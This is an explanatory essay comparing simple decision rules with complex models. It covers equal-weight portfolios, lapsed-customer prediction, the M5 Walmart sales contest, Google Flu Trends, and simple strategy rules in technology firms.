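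The weights are this sensitive because the correlation is high. At a correlation of 0.5, the same mistake would give weights of 59 and 41 per cent. When two assets are nearly identical, a small difference in return looks like an almost riskless profit, so the calculation gives much more weight to the asset with the higher return. The mistake is also common. Even for two assets this similar, chance alone would produce a gap in return of a percentage point or more in about one ten-year record in four.

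### Fourteen models against 1/N

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 1/N with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns, including those of American industries and national stock markets. Several models were designed to limit estimation error by pulling extreme estimates towards a common average, banning short sales, or choosing the mixture with the lowest variance regardless of average returns.

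To imitate an investor who cannot see the future, the researchers estimated each model's inputs every month from the previous 60 or 120 months, formed the portfolio and recorded its return in the following month. They judged the results in three ways. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the safe interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of that extra return. The certainty-equivalent return is the safe return an investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio. Turnover is the fraction of the portfolio the investor has to trade each month.

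None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of these measures. The 2006 draft gives a typical result for the sectors of the American S&P 500 index. The best possible portfolio, chosen with hindsight, had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38. The mean-variance portfolio that an investor could have held had a ratio of 0.08, and 1/N had 0.19. The best optimising models were mostly those that ignored average returns and banned short sales, and even their lead over 1/N was usually too small to distinguish from chance.

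DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how much data the optimiser would need. If the investor knows the covariances and has to estimate only the average returns, optimisation beats 1/N on average when

months of data > N ÷ (S² − E²)

where S is the monthly Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio and E that of equal shares. For the American stock market they set S at 0.15 and E at 0.12, which gives 25 ÷ 0.0081 = 3,086 months for 25 assets and 6,173 for 50. Having to estimate the covariances as well adds somewhat more. The published article puts the requirement at around 3,000 and 6,000 months, or 250 and 500 years. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, reached almost the same figures by a different route.

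The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer popularised the 500-year figure, along with the story that Markowitz split his own retirement money 50-50. But the figure depends on how well equal shares already perform, as the draft's other calculations show.

| Monthly Sharpe ratio, best portfolio | Monthly Sharpe ratio, 1/N | Months needed, 25 assets | Months needed, 50 assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | over 200 | about 600 |
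| 0.20 | 0.10 | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| 0.15 | 0.08 | over 1,600 | over 3,200 |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | over 3,000 | over 6,000 |

In the top row, optimising across 25 assets takes about 17 years of data, which many investors have. In the bottom row, equal shares already reach four-fifths of the best possible Sharpe ratio, so optimising can add little, and only if the estimates are extremely good.

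Yuan and Zhou explain why equal shares might do so well. Suppose one influence, such as the state of the whole market, drives all share prices, and everything else that affects each company is independent of the others. In a large equal portfolio the independent ups and downs cancel out, leaving almost only the effect of the shared influence, and no portfolio can do better than that. In their simulations of such a market, the best possible yearly Sharpe ratio was 0.5, and equal portfolios averaged 0.41 with five assets and 0.49 with fifty. Real markets have more than one shared influence, so this is an idealised case.

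### The defence of optimisation

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argues that the earlier studies used bad forecasts, because a rolling window of five or ten years often produces expectations that no sensible investor would hold. Collins repeats the paper's example of February 2009 in a blog post on the dispute, *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*. The S&P 500's return over the previous 60 months was −5.66 per cent, against about 3 per cent for bonds. Using those figures as forecasts would imply that investors held the riskier asset while expecting to lose money.

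Kritzman and colleagues built more than 50,000 optimised portfolios from 13 datasets, using three substitutes for the rolling averages. The first ignored returns and minimised variance. The second estimated each asset's return once, from a long period before the test. The third used all the data available up to each date. The optimised portfolios usually beat equal shares.

This is a good objection to the way people quote the 500-year figure, but the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Both blame the estimates of average returns for optimisation's poor results. Like a simple rule, the three substitutes rely less on recent returns, which adds some bias but greatly reduces variance. DeMiguel and colleagues had already tested minimum-variance portfolios, with less favourable results.

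Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) restated their argument under the same title, adding that the case for 1/N implies that all information about returns, risks and correlations is worthless. That goes too far, because even if the information is valuable, equal shares could do better if investors lose more through errors in using it than they gain.

*In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) found that even modest forecasting ability makes mean-variance optimisation substantially better than equal shares, after trading costs. Collins doubts that many people have this ability. He also cites a 2018 argument by Hsu and colleagues that most reported cases of a method beating 1/N disappear after correcting for data snooping, which means trying many methods and publishing the ones that happened to work. Collins had often told the 500-year story, but he decided to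 stop.

### Newer data, trading costs and machine learning

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the DeMiguel study with data up to 2023, which include the 2008 crisis and the pandemic. They compared 12 of the original strategies with 1/N on six datasets. The rival strategy had a higher Sharpe ratio by a statistically significant margin in 19 of the 72 comparisons, against 5 in the original study. They attribute the increase to more volatile markets. No strategy won on all six datasets. Twelve of the 19 wins came from two datasets that share the same twenty portfolios, so those wins are not independent evidence.

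Gelmini and Uberti also tested the advice to use longer samples, by letting the estimation window grow instead of dropping old months. The number of significant wins rose to 24. One model, which combines past returns with the predictions of a theory of asset prices, now had a higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N in all six datasets, significantly so in four. This is the best result for optimisation in their study and supports Kritzman and colleagues, although nobody in 1992 could have known which of the twelve models to choose.

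Trading costs explain part of the poor performance of optimised portfolios. With a ten-year window, plain mean-variance optimisation of the industry portfolios traded 154 times the investor's wealth in an average month. At Gelmini and Uberti's cost of half a per cent of the amount traded, that comes to 77 per cent of the investor's wealth. The 1/N rule traded about 2 per cent of wealth. Frequent revision is harmful here because each new month adds very little information about average returns but the weights change a great deal. *Semivariance and Semivolatility in Portfolio Selection* (2026) reports a milder effect for shares from the Dow Jones and Nasdaq 100 indices. Raising costs from nothing to 1 per cent of the amount traded cut the Sharpe ratio of mean-variance portfolios by 0.12 to 0.15 and that of equal shares by 0.03 to 0.04.

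Machine learning has improved the forecasts more clearly than the allocation. Yuan and Zhou took portfolios that earlier researchers had built with machine learning from large sets of company characteristics, buying the shares with high predicted returns and selling short those with low ones. They combined each with a 1/N portfolio of all American shares priced above five dollars. From 1997 to 2020 the 1/N portfolio alone had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.52, and the best combination reached 1.26, or 1.08 without the smallest companies. Yuan and Zhou do not report these gains after trading costs, and they warn that such profits tend to fade over time. The last step of their method was also simple, because an optimiser combining two portfolios takes only five numbers as input.

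*Generative AI for Stock Selection* (2026) reports a similar result for AI-generated stock forecasts. Holding shares in proportion to their forecasts did better after trading costs than every variant that ran the forecasts through an optimiser. Unlike equal weighting, this rule used the forecasts, but it ignored the covariances between share returns.

*Financial Numerical Prediction and Allocation as Token Generation* (2026) reports a result in favour of complexity, using a language model to choose the weights for five exchange-traded funds. Equal shares did not have the higher Sharpe ratio in any of the three test periods, though they earned more in 2024–2025 before adjusting for risk. DeMiguel and colleagues had expected equal shares to be weakest with so few assets.

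Many investors need not choose one method or the other. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, set

weights = λ × equal weights + (1 − λ) × optimised weights

and let recent data determine λ, which lies between 0 and 1. They show that equal weights give the lowest possible variance when every item has the same total covariance with the whole set, itself included. They tested the method on combining 13 forecasts of the American stock market, not on dividing money among assets. For forecasts one month ahead, λ was usually close to 1 and the mixture beat both of its ingredients. At one or two years ahead, optimised weights did better.

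Settling whether equal shares or an optimised portfolio is better may take a very long time. In *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026), equal shares had a higher Sharpe ratio than the strongest conventional mean-variance portfolio. But the test covered 348 months, and 29 years of data can reveal only differences in Sharpe ratio of about 0.1 to 0.15 or more, so an investor who switches method after three disappointing years is mostly reacting to luck.

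### Dividing a company's budget

A company that divides its investment budget among divisions has the same estimation problem, usually with less data. Ten divisions with ten years of annual results provide 100 observations, from which an optimiser would have to estimate 65 numbers. The division with the best record probably owes part of it to luck, like a bank branch at the top of a customer survey. Equal shares, or last year's shares, are a useful benchmark for any more complex scheme.

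Equal shares themselves transfer less well. A small investor can double her holding of a share and expect the same percentage return, but a division has only so many good projects. A steelworks and a consultancy also need very different amounts of capital. Moving money between divisions can mean dismissing staff or abandoning a half-built plant, which costs far more than half a per cent. But head office may know things that past returns don't show, such as that a patent expires next year, so it may have the modest forecasting ability that Allen and colleagues describe.

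The biggest difference between budgeting and investing is that a company's forecasts often come from managers whose budgets depend on them. If two similar divisions were related in the same way as the two assets above, a manager who raised a forecast from 8 to 9 per cent would win the entire budget, assuming budgets cannot be negative. Optimisation is as sensitive to exaggerated forecasts as to honest mistakes. Capping how far any budget can move in a year limits the damage from both.

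The 1/N rule removes the reward for inflating a forecast, but managers can still influence N. With ten divisions, each gets 10 per cent of the budget. If a manager persuades head office to treat one division as two, there are eleven, and the two halves together get about 18 per cent.

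## Predicting returning customers, shop sales and doctor visits

A shop can check its forecast of next month's sales within a month, for thousands of products at once, whereas an investor may need decades to find out whether equal shares or an optimised portfolio serves her better. Tasks like sales forecasting have therefore produced far more evidence about simple rules and complex models, but the evidence is mixed. A rule with a single number did well at recognising lapsed customers, and assuming that flu levels would be the same as last week was more accurate than Google's flu model. Machine learning, however, was clearly better at forecasting Walmart's sales.

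### Customers who may have left

A phone company knows when a customer leaves because she cancels her contract, but customers of an airline or a clothes shop can leave without telling it. Someone who last bought in spring may have gone to a competitor, or may just not need anything yet. The firm has to guess which, because it wants to send its catalogues and discounts to people who might still buy.

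Catalogue companies in the 1910s already had a rule for predicting which customers would return, according to a paper by Florian Artinger and colleagues in the American Marketing Association's *2018 AMA Winter Academic Conference* proceedings. They removed customers from their mailing lists after a year without a purchase. Researchers now call this the hiatus rule. Its only parameter is a cut-off of t months. Customers who have bought anything in the last t months count as active, and the rest as inactive.

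*Counting Your Customers* (Schmittlein, Morrison and Colombo, 1987) introduced the main academic alternative, the Pareto/NBD model, which uses the number and timing of a customer's past purchases to calculate the probability that she is still active. The model assumes that each customer buys at random times, at her own average rate, until she leaves for good at an unpredictable time. Few customers buy often enough for a reliable estimate of their own rates, so the analyst fits four numbers that describe how the rates of buying and leaving vary across all customers, and combines these with each customer's own record.

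If the firm did know a customer's rates, b purchases a month and a rate of leaving d, then after s months of silence

probability that she is still active = 1 ÷ (1 + d ÷ (b + d) × (e^((b + d) × s) − 1))

where e is about 2.718. Let d be 0.05, so that customers stay for 20 months on average. Ann usually buys once a month and Ben once every six months, and neither has bought anything for six months. The formula gives Ann a 4 per cent chance of still being a customer and Ben 62 per cent, because the silence is normal for him and very unusual for her. A hiatus rule treats them alike. The model uses information that the rule throws away, so one would expect it to do better.

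Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim tested this in 2008 with the customers of an airline, a clothing retailer and an online CD shop. Managers at the airline and the clothing retailer gave nine months as their cut-off, so the rule needed no fitted numbers there. They fitted the model to the first half of the records and checked both methods against what customers did in the second half. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) reports that the rule misclassified 23 per cent of the airline's customers, against 27 per cent for the model, and 17 per cent of the clothing retailer's, against 25 per cent. At the CD shop the two did equally well. The model did better only at forecasting the total purchases of the whole customer base, where mistakes about individuals can cancel out.

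The model's assumptions are a likelier cause of this than estimation error, since the model has only four fitted numbers and each firm supplied data on more than 2,300 customers. The model assumes that people buy at random moments, but many buy at fairly regular intervals. *Ticking Away the Moments* reports that allowing for this gives better estimates of who is still active, especially among frequent buyers who have recently gone quiet. *Instant Customer Base Analysis* (2017) suggests that leaving out the firm's own marketing is another problem. The assumptions can also produce absurd forecasts. For an online grocer, the models in *Need for market segmentation* (2014) predicted that some customers would stay for another thousand years.

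Holtrop and Wieringa (2020), in *Timing Customer Reactivation Initiatives*, suspected that a single cut-off was too crude for customers as different as Ann and Ben. They worked with a seller of greetings cards and gifts that e-mailed customers after two months without a purchase. The firm's rule did poorly against seven statistical models over two periods of 76 weeks. The best cut-off turned out to be 13 months, perhaps because people buy cards for birthdays, which come once a year. With that cut-off, the rule could compete with many of the models. However, the researchers searched for it in the same period they used for the test, so the firm could have chosen it only with hindsight.

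Holtrop and Wieringa borrowed their own method from factories, where engineers plot a measurement, such as the concentration of a chemical bath, and step in only when it leaves its normal range. Their version tracks the time between a customer's purchases and sets an upper limit based on her average gap and how much her gaps vary. In effect it's a hiatus rule with a separate cut-off for each customer, and Ann's would be much shorter than Ben's. It had the best overall accuracy on the card seller's data and on one of two other data sets. On the other, which covered a grocer's customers, one tuned rival beat it.

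In an experiment in October and November 2016, the firm divided 16,790 customers at random into three groups. Within two months, 63.5 per cent of those sent an e-mail timed by the new method bought something, compared with 61.6 per cent of those sent one under the two-month rule and 60.0 per cent of those sent none. The new method's lead over the two-month rule was only just statistically significant, and the two-month rule's lead over sending no e-mail was not significant. All the customers had gone at least two months without buying, so the two-month rule counted them as inactive, yet three in five of those sent no e-mail bought again.

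The firm declined to test the 13-month rule because it wasn't yet convinced the rule had merit, so nobody knows whether a well-chosen cut-off would have matched the model. Wrongly treating a customer as inactive can also lose sales, on top of the cost of the e-mail. Holtrop and Wieringa estimated that a message made some customers less likely to buy, and that these were more often frequent buyers and people who bought only cards.

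Artinger, von Wangenheim, Gigerenzer and their colleagues tested the hiatus rule on 60 data sets, 24 from retailing and the others on matters such as hospital admissions, droughts and terrorist attacks. They set the cut-off mechanically, at half the length of the training record. The rule had the highest average accuracy, ahead of the Pareto/NBD model, logistic regression (a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes) and random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. But it was the best method in only 60 per cent of the data sets. It did badly at predicting the winner of the Eurovision Song Contest, where the order of performance matters more than how recently a country last won.

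By contrast, the model outperformed the rules in *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts*, which looked at four kinds of forecast, including which customers will buy again and when.

### Walmart's daily sales

The researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised public contests between forecasting methods since the early 1980s. In the first three, simple methods were about as accurate as sophisticated ones. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the fifth, which had very different results.

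Walmart supplied more than five years of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten American stores. Each product in each store formed one series, giving 30,490 series, and adding totals by product, department, store and state raised the number to 42,840. The 5,507 teams that entered the contest also received prices and a calendar of holidays and other events, and had to forecast sales for the next 28 days.

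The organisers compared them with exponential smoothing, a method many firms use. In its basic form it keeps a running estimate of sales and updates it every day:

new estimate = α × latest sales + (1 − α) × old estimate

If α is 0.2, the old estimate is 10 and sales are 15, the new estimate is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. An α close to 1 makes the estimate follow the latest figure, and an α close to 0 barely changes it. Software picked the best version of the method for each product in each store, including versions that follow regular cycles, and added up these forecasts to get the totals. Nobody could do this from memory for 30,490 series, but each series needs only a few numbers. The method ignores prices and doesn't use data on one product to forecast another.

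The winner was YeonJun Im, a South Korean undergraduate with little experience of forecasting, who used gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts past cases by questions, such as whether the day was a Saturday or whether the price had fallen, and bases its forecast on earlier cases with the same answers. Boosting fits a second tree to the errors of the first, a third to the errors that remain, and so on. Im built 220 models of this kind and averaged six of them for each forecast. His error was 22.4 per cent lower than that of exponential smoothing, and all of the top 50 teams beat exponential smoothing by at least 14 per cent.

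Most teams did much worse. Only 415 teams, or 7.5 per cent, beat exponential smoothing, and over half failed to beat a forecast that just repeats the last observed value. Another 257 teams had submitted a forecast that would have beaten exponential smoothing but chose a different one as their final entry, probably because it had looked better on the practice data.

Stephan Kolassa, a forecaster at the software company SAP, deliberately provokes readers by interpreting the 7.5 per cent as the chance that any new project will beat exponential smoothing. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, admits that many teams may have lost interest. Even so, he advises firms tempted to spend heavily on data scientists to compare their forecasts with a cheap benchmark first.

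The top 50 teams cut the error by 40 per cent on average for the total sales of all ten stores, but by about 3 per cent for individual products. Many products sell nothing on most days, so much of the remaining error is random variation that no method could predict. Kolassa reports that the winner was more accurate than exponential smoothing on 58.5 per cent of the series, and that exponential smoothing beat all five prize-winners on 19.3 per cent.

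Store managers order individual products, so these small gains should matter most for restocking, but they may make little difference there. Suppose a shop has run out of an item and will sell three next week. A forecast of four is better than a forecast of six, but if the item comes in packs of eight, the manager orders one pack either way. Kolassa found that only 168 of 929 products from a European retailer came in packs of one, while 381 came in packs of twelve.

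He also thinks Walmart is unusual because it keeps its prices low and steady and runs few promotions, which makes its sales easier to predict with exponential smoothing. He expects complex methods to outperform it by more at a shop that always runs special offers. Accuracy would also matter more there, because the quantities sold in a promotion can be much larger than a pack.

The contest score was itself a proxy measure, weighted towards products that brought in more money because the organisers thought a retailer would care most about those. When Makridakis and colleagues re-ranked the top 50 with every series weighted equally, the winner came 13th and the runner-up 47th. The leading teams were right to tune their models to the contest score, but a retailer worried about its slow sellers should not simply copy the winning entry.

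The best entries benefited greatly from cross-learning, which means fitting one model to many series together. A new brand of soup has only a few weeks of sales, but a model trained on the whole department can use data on how other soups sold before a holiday. The three best teams still combined their models in a simple way, averaging them with equal weights, much as the 1/N rule divides money.

Pretrained forecasting models, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, take cross-learning much further. The developer trains one large model on a huge collection of series from many fields, and users can then forecast a new series without fitting anything. By 2025 the best of these models had lower average errors than exponential smoothing and similar methods on public benchmarks. The simple methods still win on many individual series, however, and the training data may overlap with the benchmarks.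 Such a model may have millions of parameters, but none of them is estimated from the user's short record. A shop with six months of sales therefore adds no estimation error of its own, but its sales may not resemble anything the model was trained on.

### Google Flu Trends

Every Friday, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, uses reports from doctors to publish the share of the previous week's visits that were for flu-like illness. In 2008 Google tried to estimate this figure sooner, on the theory that people with a fever search the internet before they see a doctor. Its engineers selected 45 of 50 million search terms and combined them into a model fitted to data from 2003 to 2007. In a test on the following year, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

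Correlation ignores constant errors, so forecasts can be inaccurate even when their correlation with outcomes is almost perfect. Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out that forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15, although each forecast is 10 too low.

In 2009 swine flu arrived outside the usual season, and the model underestimated it. (Bit by Bit's *Forecasting and nowcasting* calls this a large overestimate, but the weekly figures that Katsikopoulos and colleagues plot show the model was too low that summer.) Google responded by increasing the number of search terms to about 160. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than half. The engineers asked whether their model was too simple and revised it in 2013 and again in 2014. Google closed the service in 2015.

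People's searches changed even though nobody had tried to game the measure. News reports about flu led healthy people to look it up, and Google kept changing its search engine, which affected what people typed. The first two versions of the model became less accurate over time.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's estimates with a rule that uses one number and fits nothing:

this week's share of flu visits = last week's share

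From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by an average of 0.20 percentage points, and Google was off by 0.38. The rule was closer than Google in most weeks in each of the ten American regions. Google's average error is the same without the period before its 2009 revision, so its revisions brought no overall improvement.

The CDC corrects its figures after publishing them, and the main comparison uses the corrected ones. Someone using the rule at the time would have had only the first version, a problem Orphanides also found with the Taylor rule. With that version, the rule's average error rises to 0.27, compared with 0.42 for Google. A regression that adjusts last week's figure with two fitted numbers does slightly better than the rule, with an error of 0.24.

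The rule has other limitations. Its estimate for a week is available only on the Friday of that week, when the CDC report comes out, while Google updated its estimate daily. It also depends entirely on the CDC's network of doctors, so it could not replace the official statistics, as some people hoped search data might. Its forecasts always lag behind an epidemic. If the share rises from 2% to 3% to 4% over three weeks, the rule forecasts 2% for the second week and 3% for the third, one point too low each time. *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* proposes a second rule, which assumes that the latest change will repeat. After 2% and 3%, it would forecast 4%.

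The rule also ignores the time of year, which is useful for forecasting. Flu is normally low at Thanksgiving, for example, so a bad winter is much more likely if the figure is unusually high then. But when Katsikopoulos and colleagues forecast each week from the same week a year earlier, they did worse than the rule, with an average error of 0.73.

Google's search data may still have been useful, since David Lazer and colleagues found in 2014 that combining Google's estimates with the CDC's delayed reports was more accurate than using either alone. Google's mistake was arguably to leave out the official figures, which would have corrected the model every week as it drifted.

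The flu rule does this automatically. Nobody ever revised it, because the one number it contains is replaced every Friday. Google's model changed only when its engineers noticed it had failed and rebuilt it, which happened three times in eight years. The card seller's two-month cut-off didn't update automatically either, though it was easier to change than Google's model.

### What favours the rule

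Bias and variance explain part of the pattern. The Walmart contest offered up to 58 million daily sales figures, and the same influences, such as weekends and holidays, appear in thousands of series. Google's engineers had 50 million search terms to choose from but only four or five years of weekly flu reports, perhaps 200 for the whole country. Many winter searches rise and fall with the flu but are unrelated to it.

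Conditions also changed less for the Walmart forecasts than for Google's model. The forecasts that decided the Walmart contest covered the 28 days straight after the training data, in the same ten stores. The contest ran from March to June 2020, but the pandemic didn't affect the sales being forecast because the data ended in 2016. In contrast, a new virus appeared within about a year of the launch of Google's model.

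According to what Katsikopoulos and colleagues call the unstable-world principle, simple rules tend to do well when the future may differ from the past in unpredictable ways, and complex methods tend to do well when conditions are stable. They cite a 1998 review by William Sherden, who found that economists were better than simple rules at forecasting government spending, which changes slowly. Economists did worse than the rules on interest rates, which are volatile, and about as well on economic growth.

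But simple rules can also fail when conditions change. An airline that applied a nine-month cut-off at the end of 2020 would have classed most of its passengers as inactive, because hardly anyone had been able to fly. The flu rule copes with sudden change because it uses only the newest figure, and a complex model can do something similar by giving more weight to recent data. Relying on recent data makes forecasts more erratic, as a high α does in exponential smoothing.

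The customer studies also complicate the idea that simple rules do better when data are scarce. Artinger and colleagues found no clear effect of the size of the data set or the length of the record on the hiatus rule's lead. The lead depended instead on how much the other variables added once the time since the last event was known. That variable was the most useful predictor in 42 of the 60 data sets. It also overlapped a good deal with the next most useful, the number of past events, so a model that used both gained little. Random forests that used only the time since the last event did as well on average as those that used all the variables.

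If that's right, a firm with a million customers may still do well with the hiatus rule, and one with a thousand may do badly. The choice depends on whether a single piece of information captures most of what can be known about the outcome. It didn't at Walmart, where adding promotions and special events to one of the exponential-smoothing benchmarks cut its error by 6 per cent, with most of the gain in the totals.

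### Do advocates pick their comparisons?

Much of the evidence for simple rules comes from people who advocate them. Gigerenzer is an author of both the flu study and the one with 60 data sets, and von Wangenheim worked on the latter and on the original test of the hiatus rule. Sceptics can reasonably ask how many comparisons that favoured complex models went unpublished. The flu study raises a similar concern because it tested the rule against a notoriously poor model that Google had already shut down, which doesn't show that the rule would beat a good one.

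Some early comparisons were also unfair. Gigerenzer and Brighton acknowledge that in the 1970s studies of equal weights, researchers tested regression on new data but did not test equal weights the same way. The comparison on 20 data sets corrected this, and equal weights won.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues also cite a 2015 review by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who found 97 published comparisons and calculated that complex methods raised the error by 27 per cent on average. That average depends on which tasks researchers studied. Few of the older forecasting contests included thousands of related series, the conditions in which complex methods later won clearly.

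Advocates reply that they don't claim simple rules are always better. In *Smart heuristics for individuals, teams, and organizations*, Gigerenzer, Reb and Luan describe a research programme on "ecological rationality", which sets out the conditions under which a given rule performs well. On this view, a rule is good or bad only relative to the situation where it is used, and cases where it fails help to show its limits.

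Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, who led the flu study, reviewed the three authors' book *Smart Management* in *The Uncertain, the Simple and the Smart* (2025). He thinks this principle helps the book avoid cherry-picking successes. He also writes that he has seen contrary results and that distinguished researchers remain unconvinced.

The reply is a good one only if people can check the conditions before they choose a method. Otherwise an advocate can explain away every failure by saying the rule was used in the wrong environment. So far the conditions predict rather little. Artinger and colleagues tried to explain the size of the hiatus rule's lead using six features of each data set, including its size and how much the other variables added. Those features accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in the rule's lead over logistic regression, 23 per cent over the Pareto/NBD model and only 1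 per cent over random forests. Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer (2025), in *Fast-and-frugal heuristics*, still list open questions alongside the conditions they consider established.

Even without a general theory, a firm can apply the rule and the model to its earlier data and see which better predicts the most recent year. Such a test would have shown the card seller that two months was far too short, but it would not have warned Google about swine flu, because no recent year had contained anything like it.

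Some management rules can't be tested in this way. Katsikopoulos notes that *Smart Management* includes several that depend on discretion nobody can yet express as a formula, such as "hire well and let them do their jobs". Unlike a hiatus rule, which predicts whether each customer will return, this advice produces no forecasts to compare with what happened.

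## Simple strategy rules in technology firms

A company can't test a rule for choosing acquisitions the way it tests a sales forecast. It may buy three firms in a year, each in different circumstances, and it will never learn how the firms it turned down would have worked out. Kathleen Eisenhardt, a professor of strategy at Stanford, and Donald Sull, then at Harvard Business School, argued that successful technology companies used a few short rules to make such decisions.

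Eisenhardt and Sull (2001), in *Strategy as Simple Rules*, contrasted simple rules with two older approaches. A company can find a profitable market position and defend it, or it can build up resources that rivals can't easily copy. Both work best when markets change slowly or moderately. They argued that a company in a fast-moving market gains more by seizing opportunities as they appear, and that it needs rules because there are too many opportunities to examine. One internet executive told them he had a thousand opportunities a day and that strategy meant deciding which fifty to pursue. In this debate, the alternative to simple rules is usually a thick manual or a detailed plan, rather than a statistical model.

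### Five kinds of rule

Managers first choose the few processes, such as product development or acquisitions, that bring in the best opportunities. They then write separate rules for each process. Eisenhardt and Sull sorted the rules they found into five kinds.

| Kind of rule | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How-to | How to carry out the process | Dell splits a business in two when its revenue reaches $1 billion |
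| Boundary | Which opportunities to consider | Cisco buys only companies with at most 75 employees, 75 per cent of them engineers |
| Priority | Which opportunities come first | Intel allocates factory capacity by gross margin |
| Timing | When to act, and how fast | Nortel develops each product in under 18 months |
| Exit | When to give up | Oticon ends a project if a key member leaves it for another in the company |

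Intel's rule allocated manufacturing capacity by gross margin, the share of a product's price that remains after the cost of making it. In the mid-1980s Asian manufacturers were cutting chip prices severely, and Intel's traditional business was memory chips. Eisenhardt and Sull think that without the rule Intel might have kept giving memory too much capacity and missed the chance to dominate microprocessors. Gross margin worked well there as a proxy for a product's value to the company, but the same rule would give too little capacity to a promising product whose margins start low.

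Companies often wrote their rules after a mistake. Yahoo!, then the leading internet portal, had formed an exclusive joint venture with a major credit card company, which limited its other opportunities in online commerce. After an expensive exit from the venture, it adopted two rules for partnerships: no deal may be exclusive, and the basic service is always free. Everything else was negotiable.

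Two companies can write opposite rules for choosing acquisitions. Ispat, a steel company, bought troubled, established state-owned mills anywhere in the world. Cisco bought young, well-run firms backed by venture capital, at first mostly near its own offices. Eisenhardt and Sull regard both companies as successes, so copying another company's rules makes little sense.

"Strategy as Simple Rules" puts the right number of rules between two and seven. At a biotechnology company with no stated rules for partnerships, development managers brought in deal after deal, and scientists repeatedly left their clinical trials to evaluate proposals, most of which senior managers then rejected. A computer maker had too many rules, and its minutely structured development process was efficient but could not respond to changes in the market.

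A rule must also exclude something. Eisenhardt and Sull suggest asking whether any reasonable person could argue for the opposite. A Western bank in Russia told its staff that every investment must be undervalued and have potential for long-term growth. Nobody would propose buying overvalued companies with no prospects, so the bank's rule gave no guidance. Cisco's rule passes the test, because many sensible companies buy large firms with few engineers.

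They advise managers to treat the rules like the Ten Commandments and resist changing them often, since a consistent rule speeds up decisions and can build a lasting advantage. But rules do become outdated. Banc One, an American bank, bought more than 100 regional banks under rules that included letting each run itself. This worked until competitors cut their costs by merging their operations, while Banc One still paid for the same functions many times over.

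They recommend watching for slower growth or a share price that falls behind competitors' as signs that the rules may need changing. Either can result from bad luck, so a company that rewrote its rules after every poor year would often discard good ones.

### Enron and the selection of winners

Eisenhardt and Sull devoted a separate feature to Enron, the American energy company, as one of the most consistent followers of simple rules. Its two rules for commodity traders required them to limit risk by balancing every trade with an offsetting one and to report profit and loss every day. In December 2001, eleven months after the article appeared, Enron filed for bankruptcy, having inflated its profits and hidden its debts. Global Crossing, a telecommunications company they had also praised, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002.

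Enron's collapse doesn't show that its trading rules were bad, since much of the fraud took place elsewhere in its accounts. But a daily profit figure is itself a measure, so Goodhart's law can apply to it. Long contracts in new markets often had no market price, so the figure depended on the company's own estimates, and a trader could obey the reporting rule while reporting profits that never arrived.

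The more general problem is that the research began with successful companies. Sull and Eisenhardt recall in *Simple Rules for a Complex World* that they discovered simple rules while investigating why certain high-tech companies thrived in the internet boom. If 90 of 100 start-ups used a few simple rules, the other ten used detailed plans, and one in ten of each group thrived, nine of the ten winners would have simple rules. A researcher who visited only the winners might credit the rules for their success, even though companies with detailed plans thrived at the same rate. Sull and Eisenhardt described some companies that struggled, but did not report how many failed while following simple rules.

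Examples of successful individuals raise the same difficulty. Stanford News (2015), reporting on the two researchers' later book, repeats Eisenhardt's example of the investor Gerald Loeb, who escaped the worst of the 1929 crash by selling any investment that lost 10 per cent. In a market that repeatedly fell 10 per cent and then recovered, the same rule would have made him sell near the bottom each time.

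Eisenhardt and Sull also found that most companies already followed unwritten rules, and they advise managers to work out which rules could have produced their past decisions. When one company tried this with its partnerships, it found that it seemed to prefer small, weak partners it could control. The exercise is useful, but many different rules can fit a short list of decisions, just as many curves can fit a few temperature readings.

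### How rules change with experience

Bingham and Eisenhardt (2011), in *Rational Heuristics*, followed the same companies through several decisions, which gives a better view of how rules develop. They studied how six young information technology firms, two each from Singapore, Finland and the United States, entered foreign countries. Each firm had entered at least four countries and was entering another.

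In about 50 interviews, the researchers asked executives to go through each entry event by event. They counted something as a lesson the firm had learned only if at least two people described it independently, and they checked whether the firm used it in later entries.

All six firms began with rules about which countries, customers or products to choose and about how to enter a market. These correspond to the boundary and how-to rules of the earlier article. For example, a Singaporean security software firm first sold technical features to IT managers in Hong Kong, as it had done at home. It found that many companies there had made their auditors responsible for information security, and that the auditors preferred advice on their particular needs. From then on it approached auditors and used a consultative style of selling. Its chief executive said this saved it from repeating its Hong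 Kong mistakes in Malaysia.

Rules about priority and timing came later. After entering Taiwan, its first foreign market, another Singaporean firm decided that Japan mattered most in Asia, but Japanese customers wouldn't buy from a small South-East Asian company that had no American customers. The firm therefore decided to enter the United States first, use its customers there to win Japanese ones, and then use those to win customers in the rest of Asia.

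Firms learn in this order partly because they cannot rank countries after entering only one. Bingham and Eisenhardt add a psychological explanation. Experts such as chess masters can hold several moves in mind and relate them to one another, while novices attend to one feature at a time, and firms seem to progress in a similar way.

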